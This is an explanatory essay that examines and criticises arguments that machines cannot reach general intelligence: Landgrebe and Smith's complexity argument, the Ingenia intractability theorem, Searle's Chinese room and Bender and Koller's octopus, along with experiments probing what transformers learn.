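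The third premise also has a gap, because people can build things they cannot model. Saba (2022), in a review also titled *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, finds much of the book convincing but objects on this point. Some programs rewrite themselves as they run, and predicting what they will do leads back to the halting problem, yet they run on ordinary computers. Neural networks are a more familiar example, since nobody fully understands how a network's trained weights produce its outputs.

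Simon adds that training itself has several of the seven features. For example, it is non-ergodic because a network often gets stuck at weights that no small change improves, even though better ones exist. If intelligence requires complexity, it isn't obvious that computers can't have it.

### The Church-Turing-Deutsch principle

A common reply to arguments like this one is that a brain is a physical object and computers can simulate physical objects. The original Church-Turing thesis concerns procedures that a person could follow mechanically. The physicist David Deutsch made the idea about physical objects precise in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985), which proposed that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every "finitely realizable physical system". According to *Deutsch's computer*, a page from the University of Auckland, that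 phrase covers any physical object one can experiment on.

Turing machines don't satisfy this strong form of the principle if classical physics is right, because they work in discrete steps while classical quantities vary continuously. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer. Scientific American's *The Physical Origin of Universal Computing* gives a weaker version, in which the computer simulates the system efficiently and to any desired accuracy. Nobody has derived even this version from the laws of physics, partly because physicists don't yet know how quantum mechanics and gravity fit together.

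By this reasoning, a universal quantum computer could simulate the brain, because the brain is a finite physical system that changes according to physical laws. Landgrebe and Smith make three replies.

They first reply that the principle is a conjecture, and that existing physics describes little of nature outside artificial or idealised settings. They are right that it is a conjecture, so nobody can use it to prove that AGI is possible. But the principle could still be true, and showing that AGI is impossible takes more than the lack of a proof that it is possible.

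They also point out that simulating a brain would require knowing its Hamiltonian (the mathematical expression for its energy, which determines how it evolves) and the initial state of its roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with the surroundings with which it exchanges energy and information. Nobody can measure all that. This is a strong objection to copying a brain atom by atom, but they make a large concession when they say that they do not regard a complex system's dynamics as "uncomputable once known". So a suitable program might exist but be hard to find, and measuring every particle in a brain is probably the worst way to look for it.

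Finally, they argue that even an exact simulation of one brain would not predict an open environment, since it would only reproduce one path of a non-ergodic system. But a person can't predict an open environment either. A simulated brain with cameras and a body would cope as well as the original if it responded the same way, and so would be an AGI by their definition.

Landgrebe and Smith have a stronger answer to another theoretical reply, which appeals to the universal approximation theorem. According to this theorem, a network with one hidden layer of units (a layer between input and output) can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded set of inputs to any desired accuracy, if the layer is large enough. Landgrebe and Smith correctly answer that training may never find a suitable network even if one exists, and that the theorem assumes a fixed function to approximate. The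 theorem removes one possible obstacle to AGI, a lack of expressive power in networks, but it doesn't show that anyone will succeed in training a network to be an AGI.

### Impossible, or just unobtainable?

The book distinguishes three kinds of impossibility: technical, which depends on today's technology; physical, which depends on the laws of nature; and mathematical, which depends on mathematics alone. Landgrebe and Smith mean mainly the last. They give the halting problem as one example of a problem that no improvement in data, hardware, software or human brains could solve. They also compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine.

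In the 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith still call their claim "modal and universal", meaning that no machine will ever achieve AGI. But in the next paragraph they say they are asserting the "in-practice unobtainability" of the relevant models. They also write that they do not think "the human mind is capable of creating mathematics" that can model complex systems as wholes. That claim is about a shortcoming of human brains, and in their book they had said their argument did not rest on one.

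Rapaport had already noticed this ambiguity in the book. He distinguishes an "Epistemic Cannot", which means that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems, from a "Logical Cannot", which means that there can be no such method. In his view the book asserts the second but supports only the first. Landgrebe and Smith do not prove that an AGI would lead to a contradiction, as Turing did for a program that solves the halting problem. Nor do they name a law that an AGI would break, as a perpetual motion machine would break the conservation of energy.

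Instead, they offer a judgement about the future of mathematics. In the University at Buffalo's announcement of the book (2022), Smith says that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution more significant than the invention of calculus, and adds, "We are not holding our breath." The book also cites Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having concluded that no such advance would ever come. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority and remarks that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either.

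The word "complex" is also a problem. Rapaport observes that the book comes close to defining complex systems as those that nobody can model well enough to make reliable predictions. That definition makes the fourth premise trivially true, but the dispute then becomes whether the brain is a complex system. Under the seven features, the brain probably is one, but then the fourth premise needs an argument, and the difficulty of the equations isn't enough. Simon notes that the motion of three or more bodies under gravity generally has no exact solution and can be chaotic, yet NASA hit an asteroid 7 million miles away and changed its course.

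The premises therefore support an engineering bet that nobody will find a good enough model of the brain. This bet has some support as an argument against copying brains. A reader's review of the book, published on Astral Codex Ten (2023), gives the example of the roundworm *C. elegans*, whose behaviour biologists still could not model after mapping all the connections between its only 302 neurons. The argument is much weaker against every other way of building capable AI, because people who train neural networks don't start from a model of the brain.

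### Benchmarks and new problems

If the theoretical argument is a bet, the performance of actual systems matters. Landgrebe and Smith argue that benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, are poor evidence of general ability. One of their main complaints is contamination, in which test questions or answers end up in the training data.

Their chief example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 software problems taken from real projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Leading models scored nearly 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had checked. In February 2026 OpenAI said it would stop reporting these scores. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. They also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Leading models at first scored only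 about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder test that other researchers built partly from private code.

Memorised solutions make a model look better than it is, but some of the flawed tests lowered scores by rejecting code that worked. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that part of the drop on SWE-bench Pro reflects longer and harder tasks.

They raise similar doubts about other tests. When researchers hid a wrong option from multiple-choice questions, some commercial models could guess what it was, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the questions before. AI systems that grade other systems tend to prefer longer answers. On Chatbot Arena, where the public votes for the better of two anonymous replies, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. These are all reasons to distrust small differences between scores, and scores on old public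 tests.

Landgrebe and Smith write that it would be a mistake to think the benchmark evidence vindicates their thesis. A faulty test doesn't establish whether an ability is present or absent. They also grant that models keep making measurable progress on tests designed to resist contamination.

They do predict, however, that if evaluators keep renewing their tests with material held back from training, machines will fail on "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Taken literally, this was already false when they wrote it, because language models respond sensibly every day to long messages from users, and almost any such message is a new sequence of tokens. The prediction is only interesting if it concerns problems that are new in a deeper sense.

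Six weeks after the paper appeared, Claude and Levent Alpöge announced their proof of the Riemann hypothesis. No model could have memorised a proof, because none existed, and software checked the result, so a grader's preference for long answers could not have affected it. Because Alpöge guided the work, it is an imperfect test of what a machine can do alone, but most of OpenAI's October results needed far less guidance.

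A defender could reply that mathematics has fixed rules, and that the argument concerns open-ended situations in which the rules change. Landgrebe and Smith made a similar point in their book, where they attributed AlphaGo's success to Go being closed and rule-bound. The distinction is fair, and a proof in number theory is little evidence of how well a machine would handle a heckler or a playground full of children.

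But it is weaker than the prediction as they worded it. To make the narrower version testable, they would have to say which tasks count as open-ended before a machine succeeds at them.

### Danger without AGI

Computers are logic systems by Landgrebe and Smith's definition, which weakens their argument when it is applied to dangerous capabilities. An AI that looks for flaws in software, or tries to improve the code that trains other AI systems, is working on the kind of system they think machines can handle. The people defending a network are complex systems, but an attacker doesn't need a complete model of them to get past them. OpenAI's models have already beaten AISI's hardest test network, although the network had no active defenders.

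The book's title also goes further than its argument could support. Fjelland (2024), in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence, but may still rule the world*, accepts that AGI is impossible but doesn't accept that machines are therefore harmless, because he thinks relying on technology can seriously harm people. Rapaport remarks that an AGI that couldn't understand a pun might still rule the world.

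The reviewer on Astral Codex Ten suggests that complexity may not prevent people from building powerful AI, since they build things they don't understand all the time. It may instead prevent them from formally guaranteeing that such a system is safe. As with Rice's theorem, the difficulty would then fall on the people trying to control AI.

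## The claimed proof that human-level AI cannot be learned from data

Landgrebe and Smith's argument is about modelling the brain, but a better-known argument is about training. In a peer-reviewed 2024 article, van Rooij and colleagues say they "formally prove" that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable.

They don't deny that thinking is a kind of computation, and they grant that a program with human-like behaviour exists. But they claim that finding it by learning from data would take an astronomical amount of time or data, so any AI system people build in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that looks like a human mind but isn't one. If they are right, no future training method will get around the problem. They call their result the Ingenia theorem, after Dr. Ingenia, an imaginary engineer who works under ideal conditions.

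### Dr. Ingenia's task

Dr. Ingenia can draw examples of human behaviour at will. Each example pairs a situation s with a behaviour b that a person might show in it, and the data contain no errors or irrelevant details. Dr. Ingenia can also freely use any learning method, present or future.

Van Rooij and colleagues represent each situation as a string of n bits and each behaviour as a string of m bits. B is the set of all behaviours, B_s is the set of behaviours that are human-like in situation s, and D is the probability distribution that the examples come from. They define the problem AI-by-Learning as follows. Given a whole number K and a way of sampling from D, find a program of length at most K for an algorithm A that, with probability at least δ(n), satisfies

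Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

where s is a situation drawn from D. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the chance that a random guess is human-like. The margins δ(n) and ε(n) have to be non-negligible, which means that for large n they are at least 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. One can think of K as the memory available for storing the program.

This is a very low bar. Suppose there are eight possible behaviours and two of them are human-like in any given situation, so that random guessing succeeds 25% of the time. If situations are 1,000 bits long and both margins are 1/n, the program has to succeed only 25.1% of the time, and the learning method has to find such a program in only one run out of a thousand. Van Rooij and colleagues chose this bar deliberately, reasoning that if even this task is intractable, real developers, who have worse data and want much better results, face a harder one.

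### A proof by reduction

The proof uses a reduction, which solves one problem with a method for another. For example, you can find out whether a list contains duplicates by sorting it and comparing neighbours, so a fast sorting method gives you a fast way to find duplicates. This means that if somebody proved that there is no fast way to find duplicates, that would also prove that there is no fast sorting method.

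In the Ingenia theorem, AI-by-Learning plays the part of sorting. The problem that plays the part of finding duplicates is Perfect-vs-Chance, and its hardness comes from a theorem by Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*. You get a number k and a way of drawing examples (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. You also get a promise that one of two things is true:

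1. Some efficient program of size at most k predicts y from x every time.
2. No program of size at most k predicts y with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1. For large n this is almost exactly a coin toss.

The task is to tell which of the two cases holds. Hirahara's theorem implies that this is NP-hard, a term explained below, even though the cases are so far apart that it looks easy.

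Suppose somebody had a fast method M for AI-by-Learning. They could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance by treating x as the situation and y as the behaviour, and setting K equal to k. They would run M many times, test each resulting program on fresh examples and keep the best one. If that program clearly beat 50%, they would answer "case 1", and otherwise "case 2".

In case 1 a perfect program exists, so M must sometimes find one that beats chance by a non-negligible margin, while in case 2 no such program exists. If the margin is one percentage point, testing on 100,000 fresh examples would show the difference clearly, and the number of runs and examples needed grows only polynomially (no faster than some fixed power of n). A fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore give a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance, so if Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast method, AI-by-Learning has none either.

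This last step assumes P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems in NP have no fast method. Most computer scientists believe it, but nobody has proved it. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes", and a problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give fast methods for everything in NP. Because Hirahara's reduction makes random choices, the Ingenia theorem also needs the conjecture to hold for fast methods that use randomness (NP ⊄ BPP). Few experts would object to either assumption, so the theorem's dependence on them is not a serious weakness.

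A more important limitation is that the theorem, like other proofs of intractability, doesn't show how large a situation must be before the resources required become prohibitive. Van Rooij and colleagues write that medium to large situations will necessarily consume astronomical resources, but the theorem alone doesn't establish that.

### What makes Perfect-vs-Chance hard

Hirahara's hard examples do not resemble human behaviour. To make one, he picks a random bit y and splits it into shares so that certain groups of shares reveal y and all other groups reveal nothing. He then hides each share in the input x with its own secret key. A program that contains the keys to a group that reveals y recovers y every time, while a program too short to hold enough keys can only guess. A short program can therefore succeed only if one of these groups is small enough, and even estimating the size of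 the smallest one is NP-hard.

The hard part is deciding whether a *short* program could predict y, not learning to predict it. Hirahara remarks that Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving simultaneous linear equations, easily finds a program consistent with the examples. With enough extra memory, a developer could store everything needed to predict y perfectly in both case 1 and case 2.

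This affects how to read the limit K in AI-by-Learning. Van Rooij and colleagues note that Dr. Ingenia can buy more memory, which only makes K larger. On Hirahara's examples, though, polynomially more memory removes the difficulty. A real developer would usually accept a program several times longer than the shortest possible one.

Nobody has shown that learning is still NP-hard when the program can be of any practical length, and Hirahara describes formal obstacles to proving it. Other evidence that some data are unlearnable even then depends on assumptions about cryptography or about problems that are hard on average. A good cipher, for instance, has to produce output that nobody can learn to predict from samples. So it is very plausible that no method can learn everything, but it is an open question whether any method can learn human behaviour.

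### Any distribution, or one in particular

The main published criticism is by Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. He points out that van Rooij and colleagues use the letter D with two meanings. When they introduce AI-by-Learning, D is the distribution of situations and human behaviours. In their proof, D can be any distribution that a computer can sample from in polynomial time, and in the appendix they require the learning method to work "regardless of the distribution".

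The reduction fails without that requirement. A method might learn human behaviour very well but learn nothing from Hirahara's encrypted bits. On Perfect-vs-Chance, it would find no good program even in case 1, and so would give the wrong answer. Such a method would solve Dr. Ingenia's problem without solving Perfect-vs-Chance, so it could exist without contradiction.

With the requirement, the proof works, but then "AI-by-Learning" is the wrong name for the problem. Guerzhoy describes it as the general problem of learning a tractable function from examples. Computer scientists have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984 that some functions are easy to compute but not learnable in this sense.

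Guerzhoy also shows that the argument would rule out learning tasks that are known to be learnable. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and learning to classify them was once a major challenge. Replacing "human behaviour" with "ImageNet labels" throughout the proof leaves the mathematics unchanged, because the proof never uses a fact about human behaviour. The proof would then show that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable, although a neural network learned to do it in 2012. The same substitution would make it intractable to learn whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. Guerzhoy adds this second example because a defender might reply that ImageNet is an intractable problem that people happened to solve anyway, and that reply is hopeless for a task this simple.

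The underlying mistake is to treat a worst-case result as a result about a particular case. Guerzhoy compares it to a mistake about SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes the whole formula true. SAT is NP-complete, meaning that it is in NP and is also NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that works for all formulas. But take a formula in which every clause has at most two variables, such as

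(x or y) and (not x or z)

Each clause here works as an implication. If x is false, y must be true, and if x is true, z must be true. A computer can follow chains of these quickly, even with millions of clauses. Such formulas make up the problem 2-SAT, which is easy even though SAT in general is NP-complete, so a SAT formula isn't necessarily hard. Similarly, human behaviour isn't necessarily unlearnable just because some distribution is.

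Learning theorists are familiar with this gap. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) say that statistical problems are average-case by nature, which has made it difficult to base their hardness on worst-case assumptions. They do so for one kind of result, concerning how many extra samples an efficient learner may need.

Guerzhoy's point also undermines the claim that a real developer's task is at least as hard as Dr. Ingenia's. Perfect data and a low standard for success make Dr. Ingenia's task easier, but having to handle every distribution that a computer can sample makes it harder. Nobody has shown that the first effect outweighs the second.

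### Three barriers to a repair

Guerzhoy doesn't rule out that somebody could fix the proof, but he describes three barriers.

One problem is that a proof about human behaviour needs a mathematical definition of it. Human behaviour has a lot of structure. For example, people who play chess mostly make legal moves, and the images people respond to are structured hierarchically. Van Rooij has suggested that it matters that the theorem covers only distributions a computer can sample efficiently. But that restriction still allows a "person" who answers every question with a cryptographic hash, a scrambled number that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. Someone repairing the proof could argue that human behaviour is nearly arbitrary, which Guerzhoy thinks would be a very interesting result, but the paper contains no such argument.

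Somebody might instead argue that some human behaviour is unlearnable, because people can follow algorithms whose outputs nobody can learn to predict. Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads, since working memory is small. They use pen and paper, and learning may become much easier if the data include the written steps. If the data leave the steps out, the problem may become unnatural. He gives the example of a one-time pad, a cipher that combines a message with a secret random key. Neither an AI nor a person can learn to predict the encrypted message without the key, so failing at this doesn't make an AI any less human-like. Code may also already exist for the algorithms that people do follow, and a learner could find it in its training data. Anyone repairing the proof this way would have to find a part of human behaviour that is both unlearnable and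 worth learning.

The remaining barrier is inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some patterns over others when several fit the data. The no-free-lunch theorem, from Brcic and Yampolskiy's list, shows why every learner needs one. Suppose a learner has seen the labels for the numbers 0 to 4, which are 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, and has to predict the labels for 5, 6 and 7. Continuing the alternating pattern gives 1, 0, 1, but all eight possible ways to label the three numbers fit the data. Averaged evenly over those eight, every prediction gets 1.5 labels right. Continuing the pattern is better only if such patterns are more common in the world than exceptions to them.

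On a particular problem, though, a learner with a suitable bias can do far better than others. Guerzhoy mentions convolutional networks, which look for the same small features everywhere in an image. Researchers think this makes them easy to train on photographs.

A problem that reverses the usual ranking of methods shows most clearly how much the bias matters. Suppose each input has 100 bits and its label records whether the number of 1s in some secret selection of positions is odd. There are about 10³⁰ possible selections. An online essay, *The subset parity learning problem*, presents a proof that gradient-based learning, the family of methods developers use to train neural networks, cannot solve this problem in polynomial time. Yet Gaussian elimination solves it with little more than 100 examples, because each example gives a linear equation about which positions belong to the selection.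 The neural network would do well on photographs, where Gaussian elimination would be useless.

The Ingenia theorem goes further than the no-free-lunch theorem in one respect, because the task is intractable even though Dr. Ingenia is guaranteed that a good program of limited length exists. Most of the functions in the no-free-lunch average have no short description, so it is no surprise that nobody can learn them. Even so, a proof about human behaviour would have to show that no learning method has a bias that suits it. Guerzhoy accepts that people may never find the right bias for AGI, but as far as he knows, nobody has proved that they can't.

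### The case for the theorem

In a later paper, *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest repeat the claim in stronger terms, writing that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI through machine learning. They don't address Guerzhoy's objection. In a footnote, however, they allow that AI systems may predict or mimic human performance on "well-circumscribed tasks", and say the theorem rules out doing so in a domain-general way.

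Van Rooij and Guest's concession that systems can have limited success is hard to reconcile with the theorem's low bar. Suppose that one human situation in a hundred belongs to a well-circumscribed task, and that a system beats chance by 50 percentage points in those situations and guesses at random in all others. Overall, it beats chance by half a percentage point, which is non-negligible and so meets the bar. The share of such situations might fall as situations become more complex, but it would have to fall faster than any polynomial for the overall margin to become negligible. Language models already predict the next word of human text far better than chance. So if the theorem did apply to human behaviour, even the limited success that van Rooij and Guest accept should be impossible.

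Van Rooij and colleagues expect systems that seem human-like to do well in loose tests and fail rigorous ones, and they cite studies in which this happened. Rigorous testing is good advice, but the same pattern would appear if imitating people were difficult rather than impossible and developers hadn't finished. They also argue that building separate models of language, reasoning and perception won't help, because if engineers could then combine them tractably, they would have a tractable method for the whole. This argument assumes that the theorem applies to human cognition, so it can't support that claim.

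Van Rooij and colleagues' argument is much stronger as a reply to people who call AGI inevitable. They say that anyone who claims inevitability must show that a tractable procedure exists and that they have it. Nobody has proved that learning human behaviour is tractable, and Guerzhoy agrees that there is no proof that AGI is inevitable. The demand is fair if someone means "inevitable" literally. A forecaster who says only that AGI is likely doesn't need a proof, and can point to evidence such as the rate of recent progress.

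### What a successful proof would need

The theorem shows that no tractable method can learn from every efficiently sampled distribution when the length of the program is limited. The main claim, that creating human-like AI is intractable, is about a different problem. Getting from the theorem to this claim requires assuming that human behaviour is as hard to learn as the worst of those distributions, and neither the theorem nor the later paper supports that assumption.

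Proving that human behaviour itself is hard to learn would be difficult. In complexity theory, a problem is hard only if no fast method exists, known or unknown. For one fixed distribution, if a good program exists, so does a fast method, since the method can print that program without looking at any data. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that a human-like program exists. A proof would therefore have to consider a whole family of distributions, covering all the ways human behaviour might be, given what developers already know, and show that no method can learn most of them. The family would have to exclude distributions that don't resemble human behaviour, such as encrypted bits.

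The proof would also have to hold without a tight limit on program length, and show that the resources needed become prohibitive for situations as large as those people deal with. And it would have to be compatible with the fact that children learn to behave like the people around them from a limited number of examples. Children start with an inductive bias that evolution took a very long time to produce, so the proof would need to show why engineers can't find one that works as well.

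Even if the proof were sound, it would apply only to AI that learns by imitating people. An AI that looks for flaws in software doesn't have to act as a human would. It can try an attack, see whether the program crashes, and learn from the result without any examples of human behaviour.

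## The claim that systems trained on text cannot understand

Other sceptics accept that AI systems can hold a convincing conversation but deny that the systems understand what they write. Two thought experiments dominate this debate, one about a man in a room and one about an octopus. People often cite them together, but only the octopus argument implies anything about what AI systems can do.

### The Chinese room

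In the 1970s Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, gets it burned and storms out without paying. A program could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, although that detail isn't in the story. Some AI researchers held that such programs literally understood the stories. Searle (1980) argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that they didn't.

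Searle, a philosopher who knew no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with piles of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He compares the shapes of the symbols, follows the rules and passes other symbols back. The rules are so good that his answers are "absolutely indistinguishable" from a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He argues that a computer programmed with the same rules does nothing he isn't doing, so it doesn't understand Chinese either. He concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

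According to the "systems reply", the man is only one part of a larger system, and the whole system, including the rulebook and his notes, understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. A defender can say that the man's head would then contain a second system, which understands Chinese although he doesn't. Searle objects that the only reason to believe in this second system is that the answers are right, and whether right answers are enough to show understanding is the point in dispute.

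Philosophers still disagree about who wins this exchange, but the outcome doesn't affect what machines can do. The argument assumes that the room's answers are perfect, so it can't show that machines are unable to give such answers. It is an in-principle argument against one explanation of understanding, and it doesn't rule out thinking machines. Searle thought that people are machines that think, and that an artificial device might think too if it had the same causal powers as a brain.

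The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a forerunner of the thought experiment. In 1948 Turing wrote about a "paper machine" for chess, a set of written instructions that a person could follow to produce moves without knowing the rules of chess, or even that the symbols stood for moves. An opponent could lose to someone following these instructions, whether or not that person counts as really playing chess.

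### The octopus and the bear

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, make a different claim, about training. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) By "form" they mean the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or sounds. By "meaning" they mean a relation between form and something outside language:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents, which are what people use expressions to convey. Each pair (e, i) in M matches an expression with an intent, and understanding e means working out i. A language model trained only to predict text receives many examples of e and none of i. Bender and Koller conclude that such a system has "a priori no way to learn meaning", however much text it receives.

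In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at spotting statistical patterns, and it learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus manages small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is. It replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B often replied that way to similar messages, and A is satisfied. Then an angry bear attacks A, who has only a couple of sticks and begs to know how to make a weapon from them. The octopus can't help, because a useful answer requires knowing what the words stand for.

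Bender and Koller thus expect a system that has learned only from form to fail "a sufficiently sensitive test", so their argument is much more informative than Searle's about what machines can do. They tried the bear problem on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which suggested, among other things, punching the bear with a stick and running to the store. They also had it complete "Three plus five equals", and its answers included seven, six and ten. They wrote that this sum was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond "any pure LM", meaning any language model trained only on text.

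### What text can reveal

One reply is that text carries information about the world that produced it. Suppose a collection of text mentions the distances between many pairs of towns in a small region. Somebody who had never seen a map could draw an accurate one from the text alone, though it might be rotated or mirrored. This is possible because the geography determined which distances people wrote down.

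Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, compares the octopus to early astronomers, who couldn't visit the planets and had to explain the movements of points of light in the sky. They tried wrong theories, including Earth-centred ones that needed epicycles (circles moving on circles) to match the observations, but eventually found better ones, partly by preferring simple theories. The octopus could likewise look for the simplest account of the world above the sea that explains the messages. It might notice that some words follow the rhythm of the tides, which it can feel, and work from there to conversations about the moon and gravity. Even without the tides, physical and mathematical constants such as π might give it a starting point.

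The analogy is imperfect because astronomers could see the sky and had a language for describing it, whereas the octopus starts with neither. A preference for simplicity can also mislead. Copernicus used epicycles too, and Guerzhoy points out that the simplest Sun-centred model, without them, would have predicted worse than the best Earth-centred model of the time. He accepts that the octopus may learn more slowly because it can't choose what to observe. But he claims only that nobody has given a clear reason why it must fail, which is enough to answer an argument made "a priori". In his paper on the Ingenia theorem, Guerzhoy adds that whether a learner can infer the structure of the world from data depends on what our universe is like. A proof that it can't would therefore need evidence about the universe.

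The prediction about arithmetic has failed. Guerzhoy cites work from 2023 in which small transformers (the type of neural network behind most language models) learned to add whole numbers from written examples. Bender and Koller had chosen addition as an example of a task that requires interpreting language in terms of something external, "the world of arithmetic", which counts against the objection that it is a game with symbols that requires no contact with the world.

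They also left themselves a way to keep their conclusion after such failures. In 2020 researchers were building translation systems that learned from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated examples. Bender and Koller wrote that if these systems became as good as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they inferred that accurate translation might not require understanding. That could be true of translation. But a critic who gives the same answer after every success is no longer predicting failures. The octopus argument then becomes like the Chinese room, which denies that a system understands however well it performs.

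The argument assumes a system trained only on text, which no longer describes the leading models. They also learn from images and from the results of running code and using tools. Bender and Koller exempt systems of this kind, accepting that a system might learn meaning if its training data connect words to pictures or to the outcome of a conversation. They define the meaning of a Java program as the function from its inputs to its outputs, and a system that trains by running programs gets examples of that function. So even if the argument is sound, it applies only to a design that developers have already changed.

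### Kepler and Newton inside a neural network

Experiments can partly answer whether a network that predicts well has also learned how the world works. Two recent experiments test the analogy with astronomy directly. They use planetary positions instead of prose, so they don't settle what language models know, but researchers can compare the results with a known law.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer to predict where the planets would go next. It did so almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures how well predictions fit the facts. A perfect fit scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.) Kepler could also predict orbits, because he knew that they were ellipses. Newton could do more, because he had a law of force that also applied to other problems:

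F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them.

Vafa and colleagues tested which of the two the network resembled by training it further on a small sample of the true forces and having it predict the rest. A network that had learned Newton's law should have needed little further training, but this one predicted the forces poorly. The researchers then searched for the formula that best described its predictions in each of five samples of simulated solar systems, and found five different formulas, all of them nonsense. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which leaves out the distance between planet and sun. The same search found Newton's law every time when applied to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

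They found something similar with the board game Othello. Networks that had learned to predict legal moves from records of games often got the board wrong when the researchers then trained them to reconstruct it. But the wrong board often had the same legal moves as the right one. The networks had apparently kept track of the position only as far as they needed to predict legal moves.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the original network failed with planets. That network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens. At the start of training, it had no information that token 3,000 was next to token 3,001, and even after 20 billion tokens of data its internal map of space was blurred. Liu and colleagues instead gave their network coordinates as continuous numbers, and added small random errors to its inputs during training so that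 it would learn to recover from its own mistakes.

They then varied how many past positions the network received. To check what it had learned, they used probes, simple formulas that try to read a quantity off the network's internal activity. These are the R² values for the probes:

| Past positions given | Gravitational force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
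| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With 100 positions, the network behaved like Kepler and fitted an ellipse. With two, it represented the force almost exactly. Basic physics explains why. For a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where r(t) is now the planet's position at time t and a(t) is its acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of the sun. A network that knows only two positions can't fit an ellipse to a long stretch of orbit, so to predict well it has to work out the acceleration or something equivalent.

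This supports Guerzhoy's point that a learner with a suitable inductive bias can recover hidden structure from observations. It also partly supports the sceptics, because a network can predict very well without finding the deeper law. The networks that received more positions made better long-range predictions than the one that represented the force. Vafa and colleagues point out that finding a quantity inside a network with a probe doesn't show that the network uses it.

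Older work found structure of this kind in language models trained on text. Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark in which a map of the world emerged from a model's internal representations of words. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that text contains only form. Bender and Koller could still say that nothing connects the map to actual places. But their argument was supposed to show which tasks would be out of reach, and even an unconnected map is useful for working out which of two cities is farther north.

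### What sceptics say now

In early 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin and two colleagues argued in *Nature* that current AI systems already have general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports their case and the reactions of several philosophers. Chen and colleagues think we should judge machines as we judge people, by what they say and which problems they solve. On their view, a system has a model of the world if it can predict what would happen under different circumstances.

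The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that right answers aren't enough to show intelligence. A table listing a good reply to every possible message would pass any typed test, he argued, but nobody would call it intelligent. Such a table could not be built, since a keyboard with 30 symbols allows about 10¹⁴⁸ messages of 100 characters, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin replied that the size doesn't matter to the principle, and that language models show that an unintelligent system with generally good output can be much smaller.

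Maudlin may be right about the word "intelligent". But his argument is very different from the octopus argument, because he assumes the output is good and denies only that it proves intelligence. Another commenter in the Daily Nous discussion, Will Conner, suggested that general intelligence requires forming new goals in new situations, and that language models can't do this even in principle. If true, this would limit their behaviour, though Conner offers it as a plausible idea, not a proof. Models with this limit could still do a great deal of harm, since a person can supply the goal.

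### Consciousness, understanding and competence

These arguments have three possible conclusions. The first is that AI systems have no conscious experiences. The second is that they don't understand, meaning their words and internal states aren't really about anything. The third is that they lack competence, meaning there are tasks they can't do.

Understanding, consciousness and competence don't obviously imply one another. Searle wrote in 1980 mainly about understanding, and later restated his conclusion in terms of consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the original argument doesn't directly support this shift, and that somebody could hold that a program understands without being conscious. A system can also be competent without having either. Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis whether or not it understood the proof, which mathematicians don't yet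 understand.

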